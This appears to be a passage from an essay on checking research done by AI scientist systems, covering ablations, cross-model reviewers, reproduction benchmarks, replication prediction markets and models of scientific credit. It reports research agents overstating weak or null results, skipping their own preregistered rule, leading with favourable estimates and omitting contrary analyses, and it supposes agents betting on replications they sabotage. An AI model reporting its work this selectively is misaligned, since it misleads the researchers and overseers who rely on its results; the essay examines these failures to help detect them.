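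New experiments can catch some wrong interpretations. ScientistTwo runs ablations, in which it removes or changes one component of a method at a time to see what each contributes. In one case, its new method for medical time series beat the published one on five of six measures. The ablations showed that most of the gain came from standard training techniques that had little to do with the new idea, so the system rejected its own result. A re-run would have confirmed the gain without showing its source.

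Running the same code again can't settle every interpretation of a result. For example, a simulated reviewer asked whether TabHarmony, ScientistTwo's method for making predictions from tables of data, would work with a second prediction model. An agent tested this on 50 datasets and counted 9 wins, 5 losses and 36 ties, though its results table appears to show a sixth loss. It concluded that "the gains are real and backbone-transferable". But if wins and losses were equally likely, 14 untied comparisons would include at least nine wins about one time in five. One of the wins was large, so the conclusion may still be right.

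### A reviewer from another model family

The agent that checks the code may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote it. Dong and Chen (2026), in *CrossAudit*, found that reviewing agents usually come from the same model family as the author agent, or at least the same company. They call shared blind spots a conjecture, but the voting results suggest that the worry is reasonable, since copies of one model kept making the same medical mistakes. In their system, scripted checks run first, then an agent from a different company audits each piece of work against rules written by a person. Problems that remain after a few revisions go to a human. Such an audit of Dong and Chen's own code and data found that their experiment had not been properly blinded, and they corrected their results.

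Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had a reviewer from another model family recompute whole studies. The research agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and chose its own questions about society or the environment. It had to save its plans before running the experiments and provide a single command that regenerated all the reported numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then received a copy of the draft and its records, ran the command, and checked that the plans came before the results.

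Fujimura reports five consecutive runs, including a pilot that was added to the count after three later results were known. The reviewer reproduced the numbers in all five drafts, in reviews that took 20 to 73 minutes each, and gave every draft full marks for verifiability. But it asked for major revisions to four of them, mainly because of their interpretation of the results.

In one study, an agent tested whether adding numerical summaries of satellite images to terrain and surface-water data helps match wetlands with similar water conditions. As a control, it repeated the analysis with the satellite summaries shuffled, which should remove any useful information. The shuffled data changed the results as much as the real data did, but the draft's abstract presented the change as a gain. The agent had written a rule for this situation in advance but didn't apply it. After the review, it concluded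 that it had not shown any gain from the satellite data.

The reviewer caught this because it had the plans as well as the code. In another study, it found that the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned analyses that gave different results. Saved plans make selective reporting easier to detect, much as preregistration does for human researchers.

The research agents accepted all 40 of the reviewer's findings at least in part, a higher share than many human authors accept. The reviewer did not check the final versions. Two other AI models rated the final papers well on correctness but lower on novelty, generality and clarity.

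### Reproducing papers by other people

Fujimura's agents had prepared their work for checking. Human researchers often leave out files, rely on outdated software and write instructions that only make sense to their own team. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether agents can cope with these problems, using 90 published papers from computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the right software, work out how to run the code, and answer questions about the results.

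When CORE-Bench came out, the best agent solved 21% of its hardest tasks. By December 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 95%, and its creators declared the benchmark solved. Agents can therefore do most of the technical work of reproducing a paper that comes with usable code and data. The benchmark doesn't show how often papers come with both, because it includes only papers whose code people had already managed to run.

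Agents don't always recover the exact published number in machine learning, because training involves random choices. ScientistTwo's re-created version of the image-recognition method wrongly accepted 4.17% of unfamiliar images, compared with 3.76% in the original paper. This is close enough to count as a successful reproduction, but it affects the size of ScientistTwo's improvement, which is 2.0 percentage points over the re-created figure and 1.6 over the published one. The team screened its problems for reproducibility in advance, so ScientistTwo's success rate probably wouldn't hold for papers in general.

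Social scientists often don't share their data and code. Researchers in SCORE, a large project on the reliability of social science, sometimes had to write their own analysis code, and they got exactly the same results less than half the time (New York Times, 2026). A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the original is wrong. For example, authors may write that they controlled for income without mentioning whether they used its logarithm, and either choice could be reasonable.

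Agents could make this test much cheaper. Several of them, running on different models, could each write the analysis from the paper's description alone. If they all agree with one another but not with the published number, the authors have good reason to look for a mistake. If the agents' answers vary widely, the description is probably too vague, or the finding depends on choices the paper doesn't mention.

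### When the code works and the research fails

A paper can pass every check on its code and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the research questions of two unpublished conference submissions, so the agents could not look up the answers. The graders had spent months on the same questions. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI models and additional money for computing.

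The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to the authors' own, tested them on small hand-built or synthetic datasets, and presented weak negative results as real findings.

For example, suppose a new technique raises a success rate from 50% to 70%. A comparison with only 20 cases in each group would miss this difference about three times out of four. Re-running the code would return the same negative result, and checking the method section against the program or confirming that the references are real might find nothing wrong, because the mistake was deciding that 20 cases were enough.

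Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent, so they didn't fail because they ran out of resources. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. In Longino's terms, there was little uptake of criticism. Fujimura's agents took up criticism more readily, but they could address much of it by rewriting an abstract or reporting an analysis they had already planned.

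Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But repeating one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. The contrast with ScientistTwo's 86 successes probably has more to do with the tasks. ScientistTwo starts with a published method, datasets and a measure to improve, whereas these agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question.

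Larger studies also suggest that agents produce careful work more easily than important work. Torres describes one in which 936 agents each produced a study. In blinded comparisons with recent human preprints, raters scored the agents' studies higher for rigour and measured claims but lower for novelty and significance.

### A scale of checkability

How much an automated check can settle depends on the kind of claim. The times in this table are rough:

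| Claim | How to check it | Typical time | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker goes through every step | Minutes to days | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Computed result | Run the code again | Minutes to days | Whether the experiment supports the conclusion |
| Finding from existing data | Analyse the data with fresh code | Hours to weeks | Whether the analysis was reasonable |
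| Laboratory finding | Repeat the experiment with new samples | Weeks to months | Whether the conditions were similar enough |
| Field or clinical finding | Study new people or places | Months to years | Whether the finding should hold in the new setting |

Mathematics allows the most conclusive check. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones and the axioms, regardless of how persuasive the author is or which model wrote the proof. But the statement proved in the file may differ from the one in the accompanying paper.

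One example is an OpenAI paper from November 2026 on how the number of steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows with $n$. The school method takes about $n^3$ steps, and the paper puts the best possible exponent at exactly 9/4. Torres points out that the paper's theorem covers procedures that use division, while the Lean proof covers only procedures without it. A classical result by Volker Strassen shows how to remove divisions from computations like these, so the gap may be easy to close, but someone still has to notice it and supply the missing argument.

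A valid proof may also leave mathematicians without an explanation. Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, appeared only as Lean code. Mathematicians have since proposed a joint project to check the proof, make it readable and study the new mathematics in it. Until that work is done, other mathematicians can't easily use the proof's ideas.

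Ding and colleagues rank ways of verifying a claim by trustworthiness. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgement and a model's own opinion near the bottom. Experiments are therefore strong evidence despite their cost, but they depend on accurate measurement. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned the method it used to identify them. If that method was faulty, a robot that repeated the synthesis and used it again would repeat the error.

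Agents can now do much of the work of reproducing published results. People seldom did this work because it was tedious and earned little credit, so agents could check far more papers than human scientists ever have. They mainly need authors to share their code, data and, ideally, their plans.

In machine learning, agents can do some replication with new data themselves, by training with new seeds or testing a method on other datasets, as one did for TabHarmony. In most other fields, someone has to grow cells or recruit participants. Even Co-Scientist's drug candidates needed people to test them in a laboratory. When researchers tried to replicate 274 social and behavioural claims, nearly half failed, and re-running the original code would probably have exposed few of those failures.

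Agents also aren't yet reliable at finding existing replications. Torres describes a test of fifteen AI literature-search tools on 48 known replications in research on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third of them, and all fifteen together found only half. New replications will remain expensive for some time, so it is useful to forecast which findings would replicate before paying to test them.

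## Prediction markets on replication

In a replication prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a named study replicates. The idea goes back to the economist Robin Hanson, who presented it at a conference in 1990 and published it as *Could gambling save science?* (1995). Hanson thought academic institutions tend to reward being popular over being right, and proposed that scientists bet on disputed questions. Under the proposal, as described in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling on Science* (2005), academics would back their claims with at least a token bet, someone would keep statistics on how well they did, and society would treat the odds as the "current academic consensus".

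Betting rewards people for being right early. Suppose most psychologists doubt a finding, so a contract that pays 1 if it replicates costs only 0.2. A buyer who is right makes 0.8, while someone who waits until nearly everyone is convinced might pay 0.9 and make 0.1. Critics can also earn money by buying contracts that pay if the finding fails to replicate, whereas in ordinary science a reader who spots a fatal flaw in a colleague's paper often gets little for it.

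Hanson also wanted funders to be able to choose questions without choosing people or methods. Hanson (1995) explains in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* that under peer review of proposals, a researcher who wants money has to describe in advance how they might investigate a question. With a market, a funder could put up money for bets on the question, and anyone who learned something relevant, by any method, could earn some of it by trading.

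A bet needs a result that both sides accept, which a replication usually produces and many scientific disputes never do. In markets run by researchers, a contract pays 1 if the replication finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction and 0 if it doesn't, so the price is roughly the market's estimate of the probability of success. *Replication Markets* (2020) points out that a single replication is only a proxy for the truth. If a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a finding that everyone knows to be true should trade at 0.9, and one known to be false should trade at about 0.025, because chance alone sometimes produces a significant result in the original direction.

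### How the price moves

On a stock exchange, every buyer needs a seller, and a market on one obscure psychology study may not have any. Replication markets therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price it calculates. The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007) analyses in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. If traders hold $q_Y$ contracts that pay on success and $q_N$ that pay on failure, the program computes

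$$C = b \ln\left(e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}\right)$$

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises $C$. The price of a success contract is

$$p = \frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}}$$

The constant $b$ sets how many contracts it takes to move the price.

Suppose $b = 100$, the market opens at 0.5, and a trader who has read the paper closely believes the study has a 70% chance of replicating. The trader buys until the price reaches 0.7, which takes 100 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 84.7 contracts, and costs 100 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 51.1. The trader makes 33.6 if the study replicates and loses the 51.1 if it doesn't. If the 70% estimate is correct, the expected gain is about 8.2.

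The trader does best by moving the price to the probability they believe is right. On average, stopping at 0.6 would gain only 6.1, moving to 0.8 would gain 5.4, and moving to 0.9 would lose 7.1. A second trader who knows more can then move the price again and earn money for improving it.

The program pays for all this, but starting from 0.5, it can lose at most $b \ln 2$, which is 69.3 here. That is the most a funder would spend to learn what traders know about one study. A smaller $b$ lowers this maximum but also makes research less worthwhile for traders. With $b = 10$, the expected gain in the example falls to 0.8.

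### Markets among researchers

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran the first large test in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), opening markets on 44 psychology studies whose replications were under way in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. Three similar projects followed. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) covers 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. Many Labs 2 repeated psychology experiments in many laboratories at once. The third project replicated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Researchers betting on those replications were "very accurate", according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018).

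*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the data from four projects with much the same design. Participants, mostly academics, first answered a survey estimating each study's chance of replicating. They then received tokens to trade with for up to two weeks, and exchanged what they earned for money. They could read the original papers and the replication plans, but not the replication results.

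Gordon's team counted a final price of at least 0.5 as a forecast of success. The table adds a later project on 28 classic experiments in social psychology and decision-making, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how often someone would have been right if they had known whether success or failure would be more common and forecast that outcome for every study.

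| Studies | Number | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct | Same forecast for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 40 | 15 | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 | 11 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 13 | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 11 | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| All four pooled | 103 | 50 | 73% | 66% | 51% |
| Classic experiments, 2026 | 28 | 16 | 64% | 64% | 57% |

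The pooled result is clearly better than guessing, but single projects are too small to prove much. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* makes this objection to the 2015 markets, which did not do significantly better than always betting on failure. The economics markets did no better than always betting on success. The *Nature* and *Science* markets did very well, perhaps partly because those replications were larger, so fewer real effects would have failed to replicate by chance.

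Low prices were more informative than high ones. In the pooled data, 31 studies had final prices below 0.5, and 28 of them failed to replicate. Of the other 72, 25 failed. The mean price was 0.63, but only about half of the studies replicated, so traders were too optimistic on average. An editor could therefore take a low price as a serious warning but rely much less on a high one.

Markets did only a little better than surveys. Gordon and colleagues found that the difference between the markets' 73% and the surveys' 66% was not statistically significant. But market prices had a significantly smaller average error, 0.38 against 0.42, because traders moved them further from 0.5 than the average survey answer. Surveys are much cheaper to run, though participants in these projects knew that trading would follow the survey, and Chandrashekar and colleagues note that this may have improved their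 answers.

An even simpler method is to look at the original p-value. In Gordon's data, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with higher p-values. These rates imply that a rule predicting replication only for the first group would have been right for 75 of the 103 studies, as many as the markets. Market prices correlated more strongly with the results than this rule did (0.58 against 0.46), so they carried more information. But anyone who looks at the strength of a study's original evidence may learn much of what traders know about its chances of replicating.

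### Letting a market choose the replications

All of these markets covered replications that were already planned. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, instead used market prices to choose which studies to replicate. They invited social scientists to trade on 41 online experiments published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The 162 traders knew that the team would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the remaining 17 chosen at random.

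The two random choices were meant to keep people trading honestly. If studies with middling prices had no chance of being chosen for replication, contracts on them could never pay out, and traders would ignore them. Random selection gave each of these studies a 2 in 17 chance. The team also multiplied their payoffs by 8.5, the inverse of that chance, so that a contract on one of them was worth as much on average as a contract on a study certain to be chosen.

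Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced. A gap this large would be fairly unlikely by chance, but with only 24 studies, the true gap could be much larger or smaller. The average survey answer correlated with the results almost as well as the price did (0.48 versus 0.51). Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that simple polls may be a practical alternative to markets for choosing which studies to replicate.

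Holzmeister's team replicated studies from both ends of the ranking, so they could check whether higher-ranked studies replicated more often. No one has yet tested Co-Scientist's tournament in this way.

Funders could use a decision market to correct the literature by replicating the studies with the lowest prices. If they wanted to learn as much as possible from each replication, they would instead choose studies priced near 0.5, where experts are least sure. In both cases, they would still need to choose a few studies at random.

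### Three thousand papers and 37 results

The largest test of replication forecasts comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to find quicker ways of judging research. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers. Nearly half of the 274 claims they tried to replicate failed, and the effects they found were on average less than half as large as in the original studies.

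*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports human forecasts that two teams collected for 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used prediction markets and surveys with prizes. repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim, then combined their members' estimates mathematically. The teams could check their forecasts against only 37 independent replications.

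Both methods had a typical AUC of 0.76, so in about three out of four pairs of one study that replicated and one that didn't, the study that replicated got the higher forecast. Replication Markets was right about 73% of the time and repliCATS about 68%. With 37 results, each percentage has a margin of error of around 15 points, which is too wide to tell which method is better. Both percentages are close to those from the earlier markets, which is useful because SCORE drew its claims from many more fields.

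Another SCORE analysis, by Abatayo and colleagues, found that different measures of credibility are only weakly related, so a market price for replication can't replace a general judgement of a paper.

### Markets made of trading bots

Human traders are slow and expensive, so a team led by Sarah Rajtmajer at Pennsylvania State University built synthetic markets in which bots do the trading. These bots are much simpler than agents that run on language models. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, explain how they work:

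1. Software extracts 41 features from a paper, such as its statistical evidence, its authors' records, its journal and its funding. The features act as coordinates, so every paper becomes a point in a space with 41 dimensions.
2. Each bot starts at the point of a study that somebody has already tried to replicate. If that study succeeded, the bot buys only success contracts. If it failed, the bot buys only failure contracts.
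3. When a new paper lands close enough to a bot's point, the bot may buy, depending on the current price. The market maker adjusts the price after each purchase.
4. During training, the bots trade on studies with known results. Those that make a profit survive and produce slightly altered copies, and the others drop out.

The final price depends on which earlier studies a paper resembles. This can work only if papers with similar features tend to have similar replication results. The training data covered 402 replications, but 252 were in psychology and only eight in sociology.

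Chakravorti's team tested the bots on 30 SCORE replications from six fields before the results were public. Final prices ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76, so the bots in effect predicted that every study would replicate. Seventeen did, so the bots were right 57% of the time, the same as predicting success for every study without reading the papers. The prices did contain a weak signal, because in 62% of pairs with one study that replicated and one that didn't, the study that replicated had the higher price. With so few studies, chance could easily explain that.

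The team also ran mixed markets in which researchers traded alongside the bots for 12 hours. The average error fell from 0.47 to 0.45, but the final prices were on the right side of 0.5 for 16 studies, one fewer than with bots alone. Fifteen of the studies also had a market with only human traders. For those studies, the final prices were right nine times in the human markets, eight times in the bot markets and seven times in the mixed markets. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets matched or beat the bots in most fields. With five studies per field, it is equally possible that all three kinds of market performed about the same.

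The synthetic market was one of three automated systems in SCORE. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) reports that all three "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims". The systems had modest success at what they were designed to do, which was to predict what human experts would say about a claim. But the experts were wrong about a quarter of the time or more, so even a system that imitated them perfectly would repeat their errors.

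### Newer automated forecasts

The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to everyone. In its Predicting Replicability Challenge, which began in 2025, teams received data on past replications and had to give each new claim a probability of success. The organisers scored the forecasts with the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast for claim $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25, so any useful method has to score below that.

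| Round | Claims | Teams | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top fifth of forecasts | Replicated, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 10 | 0 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 15 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 after the first round, and that the best methods matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on which claims one compares. Teams in the second round could train on the results of the first, which came from the same programme.

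The third round used replications from a different project, on health behaviour. Forecasts still distinguished claims that replicated from those that didn't nearly as well as before, but the high forecasts were too high. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams may have expected success rates like the 52% and 55% of the earlier rounds, but only 46% of the new claims replicated. Automated forecasts often have this problem, because a method that learns patterns from one collection of studies may then be applied to a different one.

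These figures also use each team's best model, chosen after the results were known. This makes the teams look somewhat better than if each had committed to one model in advance.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable answer to the growing volume of research. Human forecasters score near that threshold. Holzmeister's traders scored 0.19 and Chandrashekar's 0.22, though on different studies.

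AI systems have become much better at forecasting in general. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, on questions from May to August 2026. The two groups were statistically tied, whereas the professionals had been far ahead in spring 2025. Some of this skill probably carries over to replications. But the comparison was not about replications, and forecasting them may depend on different knowledge, such as which laboratories cut corners or which effects colleagues have quietly failed to find.

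A fair test would give language models the same papers and replication plans as human traders, before anyone had the results. Timing matters more for models than for people, because a model's training data may include the results of a published replication, which the model could then repeat instead of predicting.

### Why a market differs from a tournament

Prediction market prices and Elo ratings both move in response to the judgements of people or agents. A market on replication pays traders according to the result of the replication, whereas a tournament adjusts ratings according to a judge model's opinion.

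In a tournament, a hypothesis keeps any points it wins by pleasing the judge, for example with long descriptions of molecular mechanisms. In a prediction market, the same descriptions might raise the price for a while, but they don't change the result of the experiment, and anyone who saw through them could profit by betting on failure.

Co-Scientist, for instance, proposed that the drug KIRA6 would work especially well on MOLM-13 leukaemia cells. A contract that paid out if those cells proved more sensitive than the control cells would have paid nothing.

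Until a market settles, though, its price is opinion too. If nobody ever runs the replication, traders have little reason to bet on what is true, and may only try to guess where other traders will move the price next. Having a panel of experts decide who wins wouldn't help much, because the market would then reward predicting the panel's decision. A tournament can also rank a thousand hypotheses today, including those that nobody will ever test, while a market needs someone to test at least some of them.

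### What a market among agents would need

An AI scientist system could let its agents bet on each other's findings. The human experiments suggest four requirements.

**Random selection for real replication.** Suppose agents publish 1,000 claims and the operator can replicate only ten, chosen at random. If the operator cancels all bets on the other claims, the expected gain of 8.2 in the earlier example shrinks to 0.08, which might not cover the computing time needed to read the paper. Multiplying payoffs by 100, the way Holzmeister's team scaled theirs, restores the incentive but makes the results much more erratic. Even if an agent bets well on 100 of the claims, there is about a one in three chance that none of them is among the ten replicated, so the operator would have too few settled bets to judge the agent fairly.

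In Chakravorti's mixed markets, each bot received $500, enough that it wouldn't run out of money during the experiment. This kept trading steady but let bad bots keep their influence until the end. Agents are also easy to copy. An operator could start 1,024 agents that bet at random on ten claims, and on average one of them would get all ten right. The operator could then present the lucky agent as an expert and discard the others, so limits on losses have to apply to all of an operator's agents combined.

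Prediction markets work by combining information from many people. If 500 agents run on the same model and all overrate studies with large samples, the market price will reflect their shared mistake. A single better-informed trader could bet against them, but would run out of money long before correcting the price for good. Traders would need different models and, ideally, different data. The total budget could also be split among independent model families instead of individual agents.

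**Nobody who can influence a replication's result should trade on it.** An agent that runs a replication could bet on failure and then do the work badly. Chandrashekar's team excluded everyone involved in the replications from trading. The same rule would have to cover other agents with the same owner, since one could do the replication badly while another placed the bets. Fixing the replication plan before trading begins would also help, because nobody could then change the definition of success.

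Some of these requirements are easier to meet with agents than with people. An operator can record every message and trade, and can separate the agents that replicate studies from those that bet on them. Agents would also trade on dull studies, whereas human markets depend on volunteers who find the questions interesting enough to spend time on.

### Thin trading, manipulation and the price of an answer

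Human replication markets are small, and those in Gordon's analysis averaged 76 trades each, with only 26 in the least active. So few trades would produce erratic prices in an ordinary market, but an automated market maker helps because it will trade with anyone at any time. Hanson explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that it works like a market when there are many traders and like a simple scoring rule, which pays one person for an honest estimate, when there are few. Gordon's data support this, since about 65% of the total reduction in error came within the first hour of trading. But one trader's price is only that trader's opinion, so a market should publish the number of traders along with the price.

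Authors might try to manipulate prices by buying contracts on their own findings, but the scoring rule makes this costly. If the true chance of replication is 0.7 and $b$ is 100, an author who pushes the price from 0.7 to 0.9 pays about 110 for the contracts and loses 15.4 on average. Another trader can expect to gain the same 15.4 by moving the price back to 0.7, so others have an incentive to undo the manipulation.

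This reply is convincing for a small research project in which prices have no consequences. It is weaker if people treat the price as the academic consensus, as Hanson hoped. An author might willingly lose a few hundred dollars to inflate a price that helps to win a grant, and correcting that price takes traders with enough money and an independent view of the study. Raising $b$ makes manipulation more expensive, but the funder's maximum loss rises in proportion. Replicating randomly chosen studies is a better protection because it eventually exposes inflated prices, provided that authors can't predict which studies will be chosen.

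The shortage of settled claims is harder to overcome. SCORE checked its forecasts for 3,000 papers against 37 replications, about one for every 80 papers. Traders can still have reason to be honest, since they don't know in advance which papers will count. But with so few results, nobody can tell whether a market is well calibrated in a particular field or has become less accurate since last year. Random selection at least makes the settled claims representative. In Metaculus' *Transparent Replications*, for example, Clearer Thinking randomly picks recent psychology papers from leading journals and replicates their main findings, and forecasters predict the results.

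The markets are also slow to pay out. Chandrashekar's team ran markets in 2019 and 2020 and paid traders in 2020 and 2021. A company may replace an agent's model before the agent's bets pay out, so the results would come too late to help people decide whether to trust that agent.

Markets can help funders choose which studies to replicate, though they don't make the replications cheaper. Suppose a funder wants to find false results and can afford 12 replications. If about half of all studies fail, choosing at random would expose about six. Choosing the 12 studies with the lowest prices in Holzmeister's market exposed eight. The gain is useful but modest, and a survey or the studies' p-values might achieve much of it for less money.

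Markets among agents look most practical in machine learning, where agents can do some replications themselves within days. A system could routinely replicate a random tenth of its findings. Agents would quickly learn whether their bets were right, and the operator would soon have enough settled claims to check how accurate the prices were.

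## What rewards an agent for good research

A prediction market pays people for judging other researchers' findings correctly, but scientists earn most of their credit for their own findings, and usually only if they make them first. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Robert Merton examined centuries of disputes over who had discovered something first, including the one between Newton and Leibniz over calculus. He noticed that colleagues with nothing to gain often joined in, and concluded that they were defending a norm of science.

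Under this priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, and someone who makes it independently a month later gets almost none. The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argues that society benefits from a discovery only once, so rewarding the runners-up would draw people into work that is likely to finish too late to be useful.

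Credit for being first makes people publish, because nobody can claim a discovery without telling others about it. Robert Hooke got around this in 1676 by publishing his law of springs as an anagram and giving the solution two years later, which staked his claim without helping his rivals. Journals improved on this by giving authors a dated record of having been first in return for disclosing the whole result.

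Competition for credit also spreads researchers across rival approaches. If fifty laboratories are working on the most promising idea, a newcomer can expect only a small share of the credit and may prefer a less promising idea that few others are pursuing.

Third, people answer for their errors because their names are on the work. *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by Susan Feng Lu and colleagues, found that after a retraction other scientists also cite the authors' earlier papers less. This drop disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

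An AI scientist system can reproduce publication with almost no effort, because software can store everything an agent writes. The other two effects are harder to reproduce.

### Six researchers and two approaches

Philip Kitcher showed how credit can divide up scientific work in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). His point is easy to see with six researchers and two approaches to the same problem. If $n$ people work on an approach, its chance of success is

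$$p_{\text{better}}(n) = 0.6\,(1 - 0.5^n) \qquad p_{\text{weaker}}(n) = 0.3\,(1 - 0.5^n)$$

Each additional person halves the remaining distance to the ceiling of 0.6 or 0.3, so the first few people matter most. The figures in the table hold if the approaches succeed or fail independently and the people on a successful approach share one unit of credit equally.

| Better approach | Weaker approach | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected credit per person, better | Expected credit per person, weaker |
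|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 people | 0 | 0.59 | 0.098 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.116 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.175 | 0.088 |

If all six back the approach most likely to work, they solve the problem 59% of the time. Splitting them four and two would be best, at 66%.

Now suppose each of them wants as much credit as possible. If all six are on the better approach, one of them can raise their expected credit from 0.098 to 0.150 by switching, so somebody does. A second person would get 0.113 by switching too and 0.116 by staying, so nobody else switches. The group ends up with five people on the better approach and one on the other, which gives a 64% chance of success. Acting selfishly gets them about three quarters of the available improvement.

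This ignores who gets the credit when both approaches succeed. If the first to succeed takes all of it, and each approach is equally likely to be first, the group still settles at five and one.

Researchers who want glory can therefore serve science better than researchers who only want to back the likeliest theory. But someone who cared about the group's success and could see where everyone else was working would do better than either. The sixth researcher raises the group's chance of success by only 0.009 by joining the better approach, but by 0.063 by trying the weaker one. A designer who can assign agents to tasks can make this comparison if they know roughly how promising each approach is.

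### When computing power follows the ratings

A system that gives all its computing power to its top-rated hypothesis is like a community that puts all six researchers on one approach. A better rule would give each unit of computing to the hypothesis where it raises the overall chance of success the most. In the example, the first two units would go to the better approach and the third to the weaker one, where it adds 0.083 to the chance of success instead of 0.075. Continuing this way would put four units on the better approach and two on the weaker one.

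A system should allocate computing time to a hypothesis according to how much it would benefit from further work. Even an accurate rating doesn't measure this, because it estimates how good the hypothesis is. A hypothesis rated 1500 that agents have already examined thoroughly may need less computing time than one rated 1350 that they have barely looked at.

Spreading the work matters more if the ratings could be wrong. Suppose the judge model picks the better of the two approaches three times out of four. Putting all six units on the approach it picks then gives a 52% chance of success, while putting four on that approach and two on the other gives 64.7%, and an even split gives 65.0%. Nobody has shown that Co-Scientist's ratings predict laboratory success, so its designers have good reason to spread the work. Some of its agents are designed to look for different ideas, but nobody knows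 whether this is enough.

Hedging works only if the approaches fail for different reasons. Testing two leukaemia drugs that both rely on cancer cells struggling with misfolded proteins is a weak hedge, because both will fail if that idea is wrong.

Agents may also have fewer approaches to spread their computing power over. When Bao and colleagues had language models derive research ideas from scientists' papers, the models without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow cluster of ideas. Reasoning models produced more varied ideas, but no model proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a suspected effect doesn't exist, unless prompted, while humans did so more freely. The scientists who rated the ideas also preferred those that resembled their own, so a judge trained on such ratings could direct even more computing power to familiar approaches.

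### Keeping an unpopular idea alive

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each approach's chance of success from the start. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) simulates researchers who have to learn those chances. Each researcher tests whichever of two methods currently looks better to them and shares the results with the researchers they are connected to.

Communities in which everybody sees everybody's results agree quickly, but they settle on the worse method more often than loosely connected ones. After a run of unlucky results, the whole community may drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Stubborn researchers also help, because they test an unpopular method for longer. But if researchers are stubborn and also communicate poorly, they disagree for too long.

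Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers abandoned it after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the theory in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

Suppose an old drug cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. In a first trial with ten patients, the new drug will cure fewer than half of them 17% of the time. If everyone reads that result and stops testing the drug, nobody will learn that it is better. If five laboratories each run such a trial before reading each other's results, and then pool the results from all 50 patients, the chance of a misleading result falls to about 6%.

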